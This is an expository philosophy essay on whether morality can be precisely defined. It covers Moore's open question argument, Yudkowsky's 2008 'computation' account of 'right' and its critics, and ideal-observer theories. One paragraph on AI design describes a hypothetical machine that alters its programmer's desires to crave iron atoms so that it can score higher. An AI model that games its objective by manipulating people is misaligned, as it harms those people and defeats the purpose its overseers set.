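# Can morality be defined precisely, and how do moral judgements extend to new cases?

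## What would a precise definition of morality have to do?

Morality is the body of standards by which people judge actions right or wrong, characters virtuous or vicious, and outcomes good or bad. Philosophers divide the study of morality into moral theory and metaethics. In moral theory, they develop general accounts of which acts are right or which outcomes are better. The best-known families of these accounts are consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, deontologists judge it by duties and rules, and virtue ethicists start from the character of a good person. In metaethics, philosophers ask what moral words mean and whether anything makes moral claims true.

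Hardly anyone doubts that it is wrong to beat a child for fun, and people are just as confident in many other moral judgements. It is much harder to say what makes such acts wrong in a way that also settles disputed cases. In *Morality*, an overview for cognitive scientists, Barrett (2026) reports that morality "has proven difficult to define" and that its boundaries remain unresolved. But a request for a precise definition can mean several things, some far more demanding than others.

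### Subject, theory and meaning

A definition might have to identify which subject the word "morality" names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* treats this as finding the subject that rival moral theories share, and it separates two senses of the word. In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code that some society, group or individual actually puts forward. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. Neither description is enough alone, because societies also put forward etiquette and law, and rational people might all accept a code of prudence. Philosophers have added further features, which Wong, in *Morality, Definition of*, divides into formal ones (moral judgements apply universally, or override other considerations) and material ones (they are about benefit and harm). He finds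 that philosophers assume different combinations of these features when they argue about morality's content and force, which undermines their arguments.

Defining morality is different from stating a moral theory. A utilitarian who holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness is making a claim about which acts are right. An anthropologist can describe a village's morality without having any opinion about that.

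Another job is to say what "right" means, that is, what a speaker claims or does in calling an act right. Two utilitarians can agree about which acts are right and still disagree about what the word means. One may hold that "right" simply means "produces the most happiness", while the other holds that it means something else and that producing the most happiness is what makes acts right. These jobs are not always easy to separate. Some philosophers take it as part of the definition of morality that it governs only dealings between people, while others regard that as a theoretical claim that needs defending. Still, a person who complains that nobody has defined morality exactly usually wants a theory, stated so fully that readers can apply it without relying on their own conscience.

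### A function from situations to verdicts

In its strictest form, a precise definition of morality would be a mathematical function. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) defines a "rightness function" *R*, which maps each context, meaning a situation in which an agent must act, to the set of actions permissible in it. If *R* is a one-place function, with the situation as its only input, any two judges who apply it correctly to the same situation must reach the same verdict. The situation has to be fully described, since a missing fact, such as a patient's refusal of an operation, can reverse the verdict.

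Such a function would count as a precise definition if it passed four tests:

1. It is explicit. A reader with no moral sense could work out the verdict from the text.
2. It covers every case, including cases its author never imagined.
3. It uses no undefined moral word.
4. Its verdicts are correct.

A definition can easily meet some of these requirements, but meeting them all is very hard. "Every act is permissible" is explicit, covers everything and contains no moral word except the one it defines, but it is plainly wrong. "Do what a good person would do" may never give a wrong answer, but only because it leaves "good" undefined. Familiar principles often fail in the same way. Nearly everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* points out, they still have to ask which killings are murder.

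Writing the theory as logic or code does not remove the difficulty. In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026), a utility function assigns an integer to each event, and the utilitarian rule permits a decision if and only if the resulting situation has the highest total utility among the candidates. A computer can apply this rule, but someone must first choose the integers, which means deciding, for example, how bad a lie is compared with a broken friendship.

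*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) leaves a different gap. It puts into formal logic Kant's test of whether an agent's maxim, a statement of what she will do and for what end, could serve as a universal law. In one example, a woman plans to murder a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. The logic yields the verdict "impermissible" only after someone adds causal facts, including that murdering rivals secures the job only if nobody murders the murderer. Those facts are not moral, and a full description of the situation would contain them. But a person who must pick out the relevant facts for each new case is still doing part of the judging.

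### Lists, rules and samples

The most literal way to define a function from situations to verdicts is to list every situation with its verdict. No one could write this list, because there is no end of situations, and it would also leave out the reasons for the verdicts. Dietrich and List show that a very large class of moral theories can be expressed by specifying which properties of the options matter in a context and how they matter. Theories that differ in these respects may still agree on every verdict, which Dietrich and List call the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content ("deontic" here means "about what is permissible"). For example, one theory might forbid lies because they damage trust, while another forbids the same lies because God does. Both theories would produce the same list, which wouldn't explain why lying is wrong.

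A rule is shorter than a list of cases, and it also applies to cases nobody has encountered. It can give the wrong answer in those new cases, and its author may not find out until one of them comes up.

We can also define a word by pointing at something that determines what the word refers to, even if no one can yet say what that is. In the standard example, from *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagines a speaker who points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water". "Water" then refers to whatever is the same liquid as the liquid in the glass, and it may take a great deal of science to find out what that is. So "water" already referred to H2O in 1750, when the typical speaker of English did not know that water contained hydrogen and oxygen. The definition works only if the liquid in the glass is the same as most of what people call water. If the glass turns out to hold gin,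 the speaker withdraws the definition.

Someone might try to define morality by pointing at clear cases of cruelty, theft and betrayal and declaring that "wrong" names whatever they have in common. That could fix a verdict for every case, but the definition wouldn't be explicit, because nobody could read the verdicts off it. It also works only if the cases have something suitable in common, which there is reason to doubt. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, denies that moral judgements share a unifying content. Harm to others can't be what unifies them, because people also condemn harmless acts such as flag-burning on moral grounds. His argument is about what people judge to be wrong, so the definition could still work if the acts that really are wrong have more in common, as they might.

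### Moore's open question

The best-known argument against defining moral words comes from the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, in his *Principia Ethica* of 1903.

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as "pleasant".
2. Then to ask of something "it is pleasant, but is it good?" would be to ask whether a pleasant thing is pleasant. Anyone who understood the words would see that there was nothing to ask, just as with "he is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?"
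3. In fact there is something to ask. A man can admit that he spent a pleasant evening mocking a stranger and sensibly wonder whether it was good.
4. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
5. The same happens with every other natural property that philosophers have proposed, such as being what people desire to desire, or being highly evolved. The question stays open each time.
6. So goodness is not a natural property.

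Moore went further and concluded that goodness is simple, with no parts for a definition to list. Shackel (2021) describes this as an argument by exhaustion: good is either complex, meaningless or simple, and Moore tries to eliminate the first two. Moore did not deny that everything pleasant might turn out to be good, only that the meaning of the word "good" could settle the question. Bertrand Russell soon used the argument against Moore himself, who had defined what one ought to do as what will produce the most good. Russell replied that people who say we ought to do what produces the most good mean more than that what produces the most good produces the most good, and Moore gave up the definition.

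Critics have attacked nearly every step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) records the complaint that step 3 assumes its conclusion, since someone who believes that "good" means "pleasant" will say that the question is closed. The encyclopedia's *Moral Non-Naturalism* sets out a weaker premise that a defender can use instead, that the question *seems* open to competent speakers and the best explanation is that it is open. But there is a rival explanation. People speak grammatically without recognising the rules of grammar when they see them written down, and perhaps they likewise use "good" without recognising a statement of what it means. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an answer of this sort to Moore in essays of 2008. Defenders of Moore reply that with an ordinary analysis the sense of discovery wears off and people come to see that it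 only spelled out what they meant, but that this never seems to happen with "pleasure is good".

In the most influential reply, which dates from the 1970s, philosophers accept everything up to step 4 but reject the conclusion. Two terms can name the same thing and have different meanings. In 1750, someone who knew the word "water" could have asked whether water was H2O, and the question would have been open in Moore's sense, but water was still H2O. So goodness might be pleasantness, or some more complicated natural property, even though thinking that something is good differs from thinking that it is pleasant.

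Philosophers still dispute whether goodness is enough like water to be defined by pointing. Derek Parfit argued that the concept of water, as whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, has a gap that H2O fills, and that the concept of good has no such gap. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's Twin Earth example, in which the liquid in another planet's lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. People there who call it "water" do not contradict someone from Earth who says it is not water, because the word names a different liquid on each planet. If "good" likewise named whatever property played a certain explanatory role in the speakers' world, and different properties played that role on the two planets, a visitor from Earth who denied that an act was good would not contradict locals who said it was. Yet they seem to disagree.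 This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to define "good" by pointing, and a lesser one for a naturalist who has some other account of how moral words refer.

There is no consensus on the argument as a whole, but it seems to support a weaker conclusion than Moore wanted, which is that nobody can establish a moral theory by announcing that it is what "right" means. A competent speaker may grant that an act fits the formula and still ask whether it is right. Even if an exact function passed the first three tests, this question would remain for the fourth, and whoever proposed the function would need moral arguments to answer it. Some philosophers think the argument establishes more. McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, reports that the most influential defences rely on the practical role of ethical concepts in deliberation. Concluding that an act is right helps settle what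 to do, and a naturalist has to explain how a belief about pleasure, or about anything else in nature, could do the same.

### What would make the verdicts correct?

The test of correctness assumes there is something for a verdict to be correct about. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Naturalist realists hold, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, that "moral facts are natural facts", while non-naturalists such as Moore hold that they are facts of a further kind. Relativists recognise only the actual moralities of societies or individuals, so their function needs a second input specifying whose morality applies. Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgements report facts. On their view, a person who calls an act wrong expresses an attitude or tells others not to do it. Moore's question then stays open because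 one can admit that a thing is pleasant without deciding to approve of it. Quasi-realists build on this view and argue that "it is true that lying is wrong" adds nothing to "lying is wrong", so even a non-cognitivist may speak of moral truth. Error theorists agree with Moore about what moral claims purport to describe, but hold that nothing fits the description. If they are right, no function that calls some acts right and others wrong can pass the fourth test.

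### Four reasons for having no answer

People may be unable to say whether an act is wrong for any of four reasons, only some of which count against a definition of morality.

A term is *vague* if it has borderline cases. Suppose a man helps a friend with a job application. Correcting the spelling is only help, and writing the whole application is taking part in a deception, but for some drafts in between it is unclear whether "deception" applies. Putnam (1975) points out in *The meaning of ‘meaning’* that "tree" has borderline cases too, and that the line between the clear cases and the borderline ones is itself fuzzy.

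An *ambiguous* word has separate senses, as "rabbit" can mean an animal or a coward. Suppose a woman back from her grandparents' village says that morality forbids daughters to inherit. She may be reporting the village's code or endorsing it. *The Definition of Morality* (2002), an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, lists four things that "morality" might refer to in a sentence of this kind. The speaker can resolve the ambiguity by saying which she meant, but no such explanation would help with the job application.

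*Ignorance* is a lack of knowledge. Suppose a buyer finds that his second-hand car has a cracked engine block and wonders whether the seller cheated him. She did if she knew about the crack and hid it, but not if she had no idea it was there. The word "cheated" is clear enough for this case, but the buyer doesn't know what she knew. Some philosophers think vagueness is also a kind of ignorance, in which a word has a sharp boundary that nobody can find.

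*Incompleteness* means that the standards give no answer even when the facts are known and the words are clear. A father can afford to keep his mother in her home or to send his daughter to the college she has worked for, but not both. He knows what each choice would bring, but perhaps nothing in morality ranks one above the other. The philosopher Bernard Gert's moral theory allows that rational people can disagree fundamentally about how to rank harms and benefits, and that such cases have no unique right answer.

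Ignorance of the facts is not a flaw in a definition, and an author can remove ambiguity by choosing one sense. Vagueness and incompleteness make it harder to meet the demand that the function cover every case. A rightness function can still give an answer in the father's case by returning a set that contains both of his options. But it would return the same set if the options were exactly equal in value, so the answer alone does not show whether they are tied or have no ranking.

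## What did Yudkowsky say that "right" means?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build an artificial intelligence that would do what is right, and in 2008 he wrote a series of essays for the blog *Overcoming Bias* on what that could mean. The series reached its main conclusion in late July with *The Meaning of Right* (2008), in which he argued that "right" names one enormous computation, which a person's brain carries out when they wonder what to do, and which nobody can write down. He reached this answer by asking how a brain comes to label anything right, instead of asking directly what is right. He granted that this is a question of fact with no moral content, but he thought that answering it would make the moral question easier.

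### How value passes from outcomes to acts

Yudkowsky starts from ordinary moral reasoning. In his example, a train is bearing down on a child tied to the track. A switch would stop the train, a string flips the switch, and a button pulls the string. If it is right to save the child then, other things being equal, it is right to flip the switch, pull the string and press the button. Value passes backward from an outcome to its causes. Yudkowsky had once doubted nearly everything about morality, including whether human life has any value, but he noticed that he had never thought to doubt this backward inference.

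The philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments that if the only way to press the button were to shoot someone who would then fall on it, we should not press it, however much the child's life matters. Yudkowsky answered that wrongness also passes backward, from the shooting, and outweighs the rightness. Ord replied that we can add goodness and badness together but not rightness and wrongness, and that it is then simpler to add up the goodness along each possible course of action and choose the best total. Ord seems to be right, but the correction barely affects what follows, because Yudkowsky needs only the point that an act often gets its value from something else.

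That raises the problem of where value comes from. In Yudkowsky's example, a man demands a stranger's wallet because handing it over would give him the money, which he says he ought to have. His reason has the usual form, but we still need to ask why he ought to have the money. Similarly, if someone says the child should live because she could become a great scientist, we can ask why we should want great scientists. A general rule that it is better for children to live covers this child, but we can ask where the rule came from. If every "should" has to come from an earlier "should", it is hard to see how there could be a first one.

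### What the brain computes

Yudkowsky explains "should" by describing how a planner works. A simple planning program searches forward from the actions open to it and marks each situation it could reach. It also searches backward from the outcomes it has to bring about and marks each situation that leads to one of them. When a situation has both marks, the program has a plan. In a machine for saving children, the backward mark could be a single bit that means "leads to the child living". Yudkowsky proposes that "should" is how such a process feels from the inside to a human, who cannot see it working.

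Yudkowsky uses an example about counting to argue that rightness, on this account, is not an illusion. In the example, people who look at a group of objects automatically see the remainder left when the number of objects is divided by five. They see the same quality in 17 pebbles as in 2 pebbles, though they may not know how to count. They would be wrong to think that this quality is a physical feature of the pebbles, like electric charge. But 17 does leave a remainder of 2, and anyone who reports a remainder of 3 has made a mistake. Claims about a property can be true or false as long as there is a stable way to compute it, even if the people making the claims could not state the method.

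For the child-saving machine, "should" means "leads to the child living". Yudkowsky thinks that for a human being it means something much broader, including who survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and whether justice has been served, among many other things. In *The Meaning of Right*, he also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if she heard them. Her present values then approximate the morality she would have after hearing them all, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". This allows us to say that people who approved of slavery were mistaken, rather than that they merely wanted something different.

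No one can write this computation down, because it is too large and the people who constantly use it don't know what it is, just as they couldn't list their own neurons. Even a person who had the complete specification would not have the computing power to search through all the arguments that might persuade her.

Two weeks later Yudkowsky explained what he meant the word "computation" to convey. Someone who counts 19 pebbles along one side of a rectangle of pebbles and 103 along the other can go home and work out that there are 1,957 in total without looking at them again. Someone who sees a slave being whipped can also go home, imagine himself in the slave's place and conclude that slavery is wrong. Both reach a new conclusion without further observation. Yudkowsky thinks that moral error is like error in arithmetic. Two people who multiply the same numbers separately should get the same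 result. If one of them gets 1,959, she has made an error, even though her brain obeyed the laws of physics throughout, because it did not carry out the multiplication she had in mind.

### The murder pill and the two calculators

Yudkowsky uses "right" to mean a function whose only input is the situation. His own moral sense fixes which function he means, but it is not an input. The word "sexy" can be used in the same way, to stand for one particular taste, and then the only input is the person admired. It can also stand for a function of two inputs, an admirer and the person admired, so that the same person may be sexy to one admirer and not to another.

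To show the difference, he imagines that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. If rightness took the judge as an input, the judge would now be Yudkowsky after the pill, and killing would be right. On his account, killing would still be wrong according to the function he called "right" before the pill. He might kill people anyway, but something other than morality would then be controlling his actions. His new desires could still matter as facts about the situation, for instance if frustrating them made him miserable, but they would not change which function determines what is right.

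People often say that even if they thought it was right to kill someone, that wouldn't make it right. Yudkowsky can agree without accepting that moral facts exist apart from human minds, though the remark seems to require such facts. This is probably the most attractive feature of his account.

Yudkowsky made the same point in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (8 August 2008) by comparing two calculators on which someone presses 2, + and 3. The first computes the sum of 2 and 3, so only 5 is correct. The second computes whatever it displays when someone presses those keys, so any answer it displays is correct, even 40. A person who used "right" to mean "whatever I end up deciding" would be like the second calculator and could never be wrong. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the first, except that they cannot inspect their own workings to find out what they are computing.

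The contrast came out of a problem in AI design. Suppose a programmer builds a machine to do what he wants, and it scores an outcome higher the more strongly he wants it and the more of it there is. If he mildly wants something scarce, the machine can get a higher score by changing him to crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying it. Hardly anyone would call that a good future, so we cannot be judging futures only by whether the people in them get what they want.

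One commenter objected that people do change their desires to suit what is easy to get. Some take up ascetic philosophies, and few would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another replied that these people change only the desires that serve as a means to something else. This answers the vegetable juice example, but it is less convincing for an ascetic who has come to think that pleasure is worth nothing in itself.

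### The answer to Moore

Yudkowsky answers Moore's open question by replacing "right" and "good" with what he thinks they stand for. Asking why it was right to pull a lever has an informative answer, such as that a child survived as a result, and he compares it to asking why 2 + 2 = 4. He compares asking why happiness is good to asking why 4 = 4, because it amounts to asking why happiness matches a standard made up of happiness, survival, justice, individuality and so on. The same applies to asking whether this whole standard, "that big function", is really right. In his view, "that big function" and "right" refer to the same computation, so the question written out in full would become whether A = A.

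Moore could answer that the question doesn't feel like asking whether A = A. Yudkowsky (2012), in *By Which It May Be Judged*, agrees that it wouldn't feel that way even if somebody had written out the function exactly. A person cannot see how her own brain works, so she would not recognise the function as a description of what she already does. Similarly, an exact description of the nerve signals for blue does not look blue.

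This is a fair reply to Moore's argument that an open question shows a difference in meaning, but it doesn't support any particular function. A hedonist could say just as fairly that "good" means "pleasant", and that the question only feels open because people can't inspect their own brains. Since no one can carry out the full substitution, no one can check that the question would then stop being open. The reply also assumes that "right" means the computation, when the computation might only be what causes people to use the word.

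### Toby Ord's questions

Ord tried to summarize the position as "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* to explain why this was wrong. He thought it described the calculator that reports its own output. In his own version, "I should X" means that X answers a question that begins "What will save my people?" and also covers how we can all have more fun, how we can get more control over our lives, what the funniest jokes are, and a thousand other things.

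Ord then asked about the origin of Q_P, his name for the question that gives "should" its meaning for a person P. He asked whether it was what P would want after hearing all the best factual and moral arguments. He also asked whether a change in P's preferences would change what she meant by "should", or whether she would have been wrong either before or after the change.

Yudkowsky answered that this conflated several questions. Evolution and culture caused P to have Q_P. P appeals to Q_P to justify a guess about what is good, and she would have to do the same to justify Q_P itself. He regarded Q_P as a starting state that includes a specification of how it changes in response to arguments. Working those changes through gives P's extrapolated volition, which he wrote as EV_Q_P. When P's preferences change because of something already in Q_P or EV_Q_P, she makes moral progress and stays within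 the same "frame of moral reference", which in his view we share with the ancient Greeks. If a hostile AI reprograms her brain, it harms her, and something other than "should" then directs her actions.

Ord still could not tell what a given person's question was, so he made up a simple case. Mary values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would bring her to value the sum of everyone's pleasure, and no argument would change her values after that. Is Q_Mary "What maximises Mary's pleasure?" or "What maximises the sum of pleasure?" Yudkowsky replied that Q_Mary includes both her concern for her own pleasure and her responsiveness to the arguments. EV_Q_Mary may well be the question about the sum, and the ordinary word "should" refers to EV_Q_Mary, so Mary should promote everyone's pleasure now, although she does not yet care about it.

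Ord's sentence gives the same result for Mary. The two accounts differ over the pill, since a man who has taken it might know every fact and still attempt murder. They agree again if we take Ord's sentence to be about what the speaker, as he is before any pill, would attempt with full information. We would still have to say which changes count as becoming better informed and which count as damage.

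Ord pressed Yudkowsky on whether it mattered if Mary was strongly opposed to changing. Yudkowsky said that a drug is not an argument, and that a person could reject the change it would make in her. Some religious fundamentalists, though, might insist on never changing at all. He would always count responsiveness to factual arguments as valid, but admitted, "that itself is a moral judgment on my part".

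Ord also imagined that P now approves of the values she will have next year, and next year will approve of the values she will have the year after, but now condemns that last set. This raises the question of whether two good changes can add up to a bad one. Yudkowsky called the result progress, and added that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation. But a slow corruption of someone's values would look the same if they approved of each step at the time.

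A commenter on LessWrong's 2012 rerun of *Morality as Fixed Computation* made Mary's case harder. In the commenter's version, Mary responds to the moral arguments only because of a bug in her brain, and is otherwise content with her selfish desires. Someone would then have to decide whether the bug is part of Q_Mary or interferes with it, and the facts about her brain may not be enough to decide this.

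Another participant in the 2008 discussion asked why Yudkowsky did not simply define the approved changes as those that bring a person closer to having heard and understood all relevant arguments. Yudkowsky replied that the word "relevant" already assumes that some influences are approved and others are not. He added that people are not very coherent, and that hearing the same arguments in a different order might lead them to settle on different values. Somebody therefore has to specify the conditions of the extrapolation, and others can challenge that choice on moral grounds. The extrapolation cannot specify its own conditions, because if EV_Q_P were defined by its own output, the calculation would either never end or permit any result. For the design of an AI, he hoped to run the extrapolation with the arguments in every order and look for agreement among the results, an idea he called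 coherent extrapolated volition.

These concessions make the account more honest but much less precise. In July he seemed to be describing a computation that already existed in the brain and could be discovered. By the end of the exchange with Ord, part of that computation's content depended on a decision about how to extrapolate.

### How precise is the definition?

A precise definition of morality has to be explicit, cover every case, use no undefined moral word and give correct verdicts. Yudkowsky's account is not explicit, and he did not claim it was. His lists of what matters end in ellipses, and he warned readers that they could not use his metaethics to settle a moral debate without first building the AI he had in mind. The father torn between his mother's home and his daughter's college cannot use it to decide.

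The function covers every case only if the extrapolation always reaches an answer, and Yudkowsky does not promise that it will. His account also uses moral words, since "justice" is on his list, and deciding which arguments count requires a further moral judgement. He could reply that the computation in the brain contains no words, but that would not remove the moral judgement from the choice of extrapolation.

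The first commenter on *The Meaning of Right* had found a related gap. Yudkowsky's definition of "right" includes the arguments that would sway us, and the commenter asked what they would sway us to do. If they would lead us to act, morality is what we would want after thinking everything through, but if they would lead us only to agree that an act is "moral", we still need to know what we would be agreeing to.

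Yudkowsky's account meets the standard of correctness too easily. If "right" simply means what the function returns, a verdict that follows from the function cannot be false, and the account offers no independent check for someone who doubts that the word means this.

This makes more sense as a definition by pointing, like Putnam's definition of "water", except that Yudkowsky in effect points to the computation in his own head. Many of his readers felt cheated. One wrote that he had left an important black box unopened. Another complained that he had only replaced the question of which acts are right with the question of which computation to follow, and offered a rival function that scores acts by submission, worship and the conquest of heathens.

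Yudkowsky's best answer to them is in the essay itself. Someone who knew nothing about rightness would have no grounds for denying that the principle "Do whatever Emperor Ming says" was the whole of morality. We do deny it, so we must know something about the function, even though we cannot state it. This is a good answer to someone who suspects that "right" means nothing, or could mean anything, but it doesn't much help two people who each consult their own moral sense and get different verdicts.

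### Is it relativism?

Allan Crossman, who commented on both essays, thought that Yudkowsky was a relativist without admitting it. He accepted that whether an act is right or wrong according to a given function, say Morality_8472, is a matter of fact, but he asked why we should choose Morality_8472 over Morality_11283. Yudkowsky replied by asking what Crossman's word "should" meant, if not Morality_8472 or some other such function. Another reader answered that it could mean "rationally preferable", by standards of reasoning that favour no morality in advance. That would meet the challenge if those standards singled out one morality, but the reader did not try to show that they do.

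Yudkowsky's function lacks the second input that a relativist's would need. He seems to qualify as a moral realist, because no change in anyone's opinions alters what the function returns. He described his metaethics as real and objective, but not universal. But the speaker's identity matters earlier, in determining which function the word "right" names. His stock example is a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. According to *By Which It May Be Judged*, this machine makes no moral mistake in its reasoning, because it is not reasoning about what is right. It ranks actions by a different standard, for which Yudkowsky made up the word "clippyflurph". So the machine and a human being could not contradict each other about what is right, any more than the visitor to Twin Earth and the locals could, which is a tolerable result for paperclip machines.

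By 2012 Yudkowsky was saying that rightness is logical, not physical. He argued that if a stone tablet listed every moral truth and someone carved into it that killing babies is good, killing babies would still be wrong, and that no other physical change would make it right either. He concluded that moral judgement is "logic all the way down". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, agreed with much of this but not with the conclusion. Logic needs axioms, and he thought Yudkowsky had sneaked in the axiom that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. In his view, the biology of conscious social animals like us justifies that axiom, and neither logic nor physics does.

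Readers of Pigliucci's blog told him that he and Yudkowsky disagreed less than he supposed, since Yudkowsky could accept that biology explains why humans care about this function rather than another. Pigliucci was not persuaded, and there seems to be a difference. If biology justifies the axioms, a species with a different nature could be right to live by different ones, whereas if biology only explains which function humans compute, that species may be doing wrong without caring. The pill argument commits Yudkowsky to the second view. Pigliucci still has a point, because we can use logic to work out what follows from a function, but not to show that the function deserves to be called "right". When Yudkowsky argues that it does, he uses the same function to justify the claim.

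In *Morality Isn't Logical*, Wei Dai (2012), another LessWrong contributor, raised a different objection to the comparison with logic. Dai observes that anyone who has verified a proof in a consistent system can stop worrying that somebody will prove the opposite, whereas people constantly overturn moral arguments with other moral arguments. Pigliucci replied, correctly, that logic also includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where nobody expects proofs of that kind. But his reply doesn't address Dai's more serious worry, that the same person might accept an entirely different set of conclusions after hearing the arguments in a different order. If so, a person's brain determines a single extrapolated function only once the order is specified.

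### Do people share one function?

Much of the account's appeal depends on the assumption that human beings share the same moral function. One commenter on *The Meaning of Right* imagined Bob, whose function comes down to satisfying as many preferences as possible, and Sally, whose function tests whether a rational agent could will her maxim as a universal law. Both are fully rational and know all the facts. Each has a one-place function, but this doesn't settle their dispute. The commenter then said it would be convenient if the Nazis had misapplied a function they shared with everyone else, but asked what follows if they had correctly applied a different one.

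Yudkowsky replied that humans are psychologically very alike. They have the same kind of brain from the same evolutionary history, and they tend to find the same arguments compelling. If three people find a pie, they will all think of taking a third each. When people disagree, their views may be rough approximations of what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. He thought any present disagreement could probably be resolved this way, except those with psychopaths.

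A reader called Mike Blume asked whether this could be true of a father who wants his daughter's clitoris cut off. Yudkowsky told him to imagine that the father knew the different lives his daughter might lead as fully as if he had lived them himself. Most people would expect that knowledge to change the father's mind, though nobody can test this.

Yudkowsky returns to the pie in *By Which It May Be Judged*. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy wants equal shares, and Xannon thinks a fair division would give equal weight to everyone's ideas of what is fair. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. He rejects the idea that fairness is whatever everyone thinks is fair, because that definition is circular and leaves unspecified what they are all thinking about. In more complicated cases, he sees three possible sources of disagreement. People may misapply a shared standard, for example by dividing by three incorrectly.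 They may have the facts wrong, for example by believing there are two pies. Or they may attach the word "fair" to different functions, in which case they want different things and don't disagree about fairness.

If Bob and Sally have different functions, then by the same reasoning they do not disagree about what is right. When Sally says that breaking a promise is wrong and Bob says that it isn't, both may be telling the truth. That is hard to believe, because Bob seems to be denying exactly what Sally asserts. Yudkowsky replies that such cases are rare among humans, but shared ancestry is weak evidence of this, since people also inherit much the same capacity for language and grow up speaking different languages. In his replies to Ord, he conceded that moral argument is not guaranteed to lead even one person to a unique set of values, let alone everyone to the same set.

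The account also has trouble with a single stubborn person. Another critic in the 2008 discussion described someone with inconsistent moral beliefs that no argument will ever change. If his morality is his present values together with whatever arguments would change them, and no argument would, he appears to be computing his morality perfectly. To call him mistaken, Yudkowsky would have to specify an extrapolation that changes him in a way no argument could.

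## Can "right" mean what an idealised person would judge?

Long before Yudkowsky wrote his essays, philosophers were defining "right" by what an improved judge would approve of. They had the same difficulty as he did in saying what counts as an improvement. Their definitions have a common form:

*An act X is right if and only if a judge improved in ways C would approve of X.*

C is the idealisation, a list of improvements such as more facts, more time or clearer thought. Suppose a nurse approves of giving a patient penicillin because she doesn't know that he is allergic to it. If she knew, she would disapprove. Under the formula, we can call her mistaken without supposing that moral facts exist apart from anyone's attitudes, because her approval conflicts with what she herself would judge if she knew about the allergy.

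For this to work as a definition, C has to avoid moral words. We could stipulate that a judge has thought properly only if she reaches certain approved conclusions. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, notes that this would guarantee agreement only by building the conclusions into the description of good thinking. The judge's approval also has to be what makes the act right. Moore could have accepted the formula as true, because an ideal judge would notice which acts are right, and still denied that it was a definition.

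### Four ways of filling in C

The American philosopher Roderick Firth gave the classic version in 1952. His ideal observer knows every non-ethical fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once, including how everyone affected by an act would feel. The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth leaves out the ethical facts because an observer who already knew which acts were right would make the definition circular. It is hard to say what "normal" means for a being who knows everything, and harder to predict how it would react. On Firth's account, a moral claim is true exactly when every ideal observer would react in the relevant way. So if one observer would approve of an act and another would disapprove, the act is neither right nor wrong.

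David Lewis offered a theory of value in general, from which one could derive a theory of rightness. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines values as exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so an addict who wishes he had no craving for heroin doesn't value heroin. The ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. The definition depends on who "we" are. If the word covers all human beings, a few people with unusual dispositions could mean that nothing is a value. If it covers only people who are disposed as the speaker is, two speakers can call opposite things valuable without contradicting each other. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes this failure to converge as a recurring problem for theories of this kind. Lewis's theory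 also doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he admitted that "it comes too close for comfort".

Moral judgements seem to express beliefs, and they seem to motivate the people who make them, but beliefs don't seem to motivate anyone without a desire. Michael Smith set out this puzzle in a symposium with Lewis and Mark Johnston, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he answered that to believe an act is right is to believe something about what one would want if one were fully rational. A person who believes this but has no desire to act is then irrational by her own standards. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, uses her imagination properly, is free of depression and similar disturbances, and has desires that fit together. The rational self is an adviser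 rather than a model to copy. If a heavy drinker were fully rational, he might be able to enjoy one glass of wine and go home, but he would want his actual self to stay out of the bar.

Smith added that a desire gives us a reason only if all fully rational people would come to share it. As Sobel explains, Smith treats tastes as part of a person's circumstances, so everybody could agree that someone who prefers wine to beer has a reason to go to a wine bar. Ideals are harder to treat this way, because someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even if he comes to enjoy it. Rational people would therefore have to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and they would have to share the ideals, including some that have little to do with morality, such as always dressing fashionably. They could easily agree on something as vague as wanting to live a good life, but that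 wouldn't settle any moral dispute. Smith's condition also implies that someone who follows the whole procedure faultlessly, and then learns that other people ended up with different desires, has no reason to do anything at all.

Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concluded that the route he had taken in the book "leads to a dead end". He still connects value with what we would desire, but he now starts from what it is to be an agent, a being that can know the world and satisfy its desires in it. He argues that this makes all reflective agents subject to moral requirements. In a later chapter, *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) derives two moral principles, one similar to a deontologist's and the other to a consequentialist's, and holds that we need to weigh them against each other. An exact definition built on this theory would have to specify the weights.

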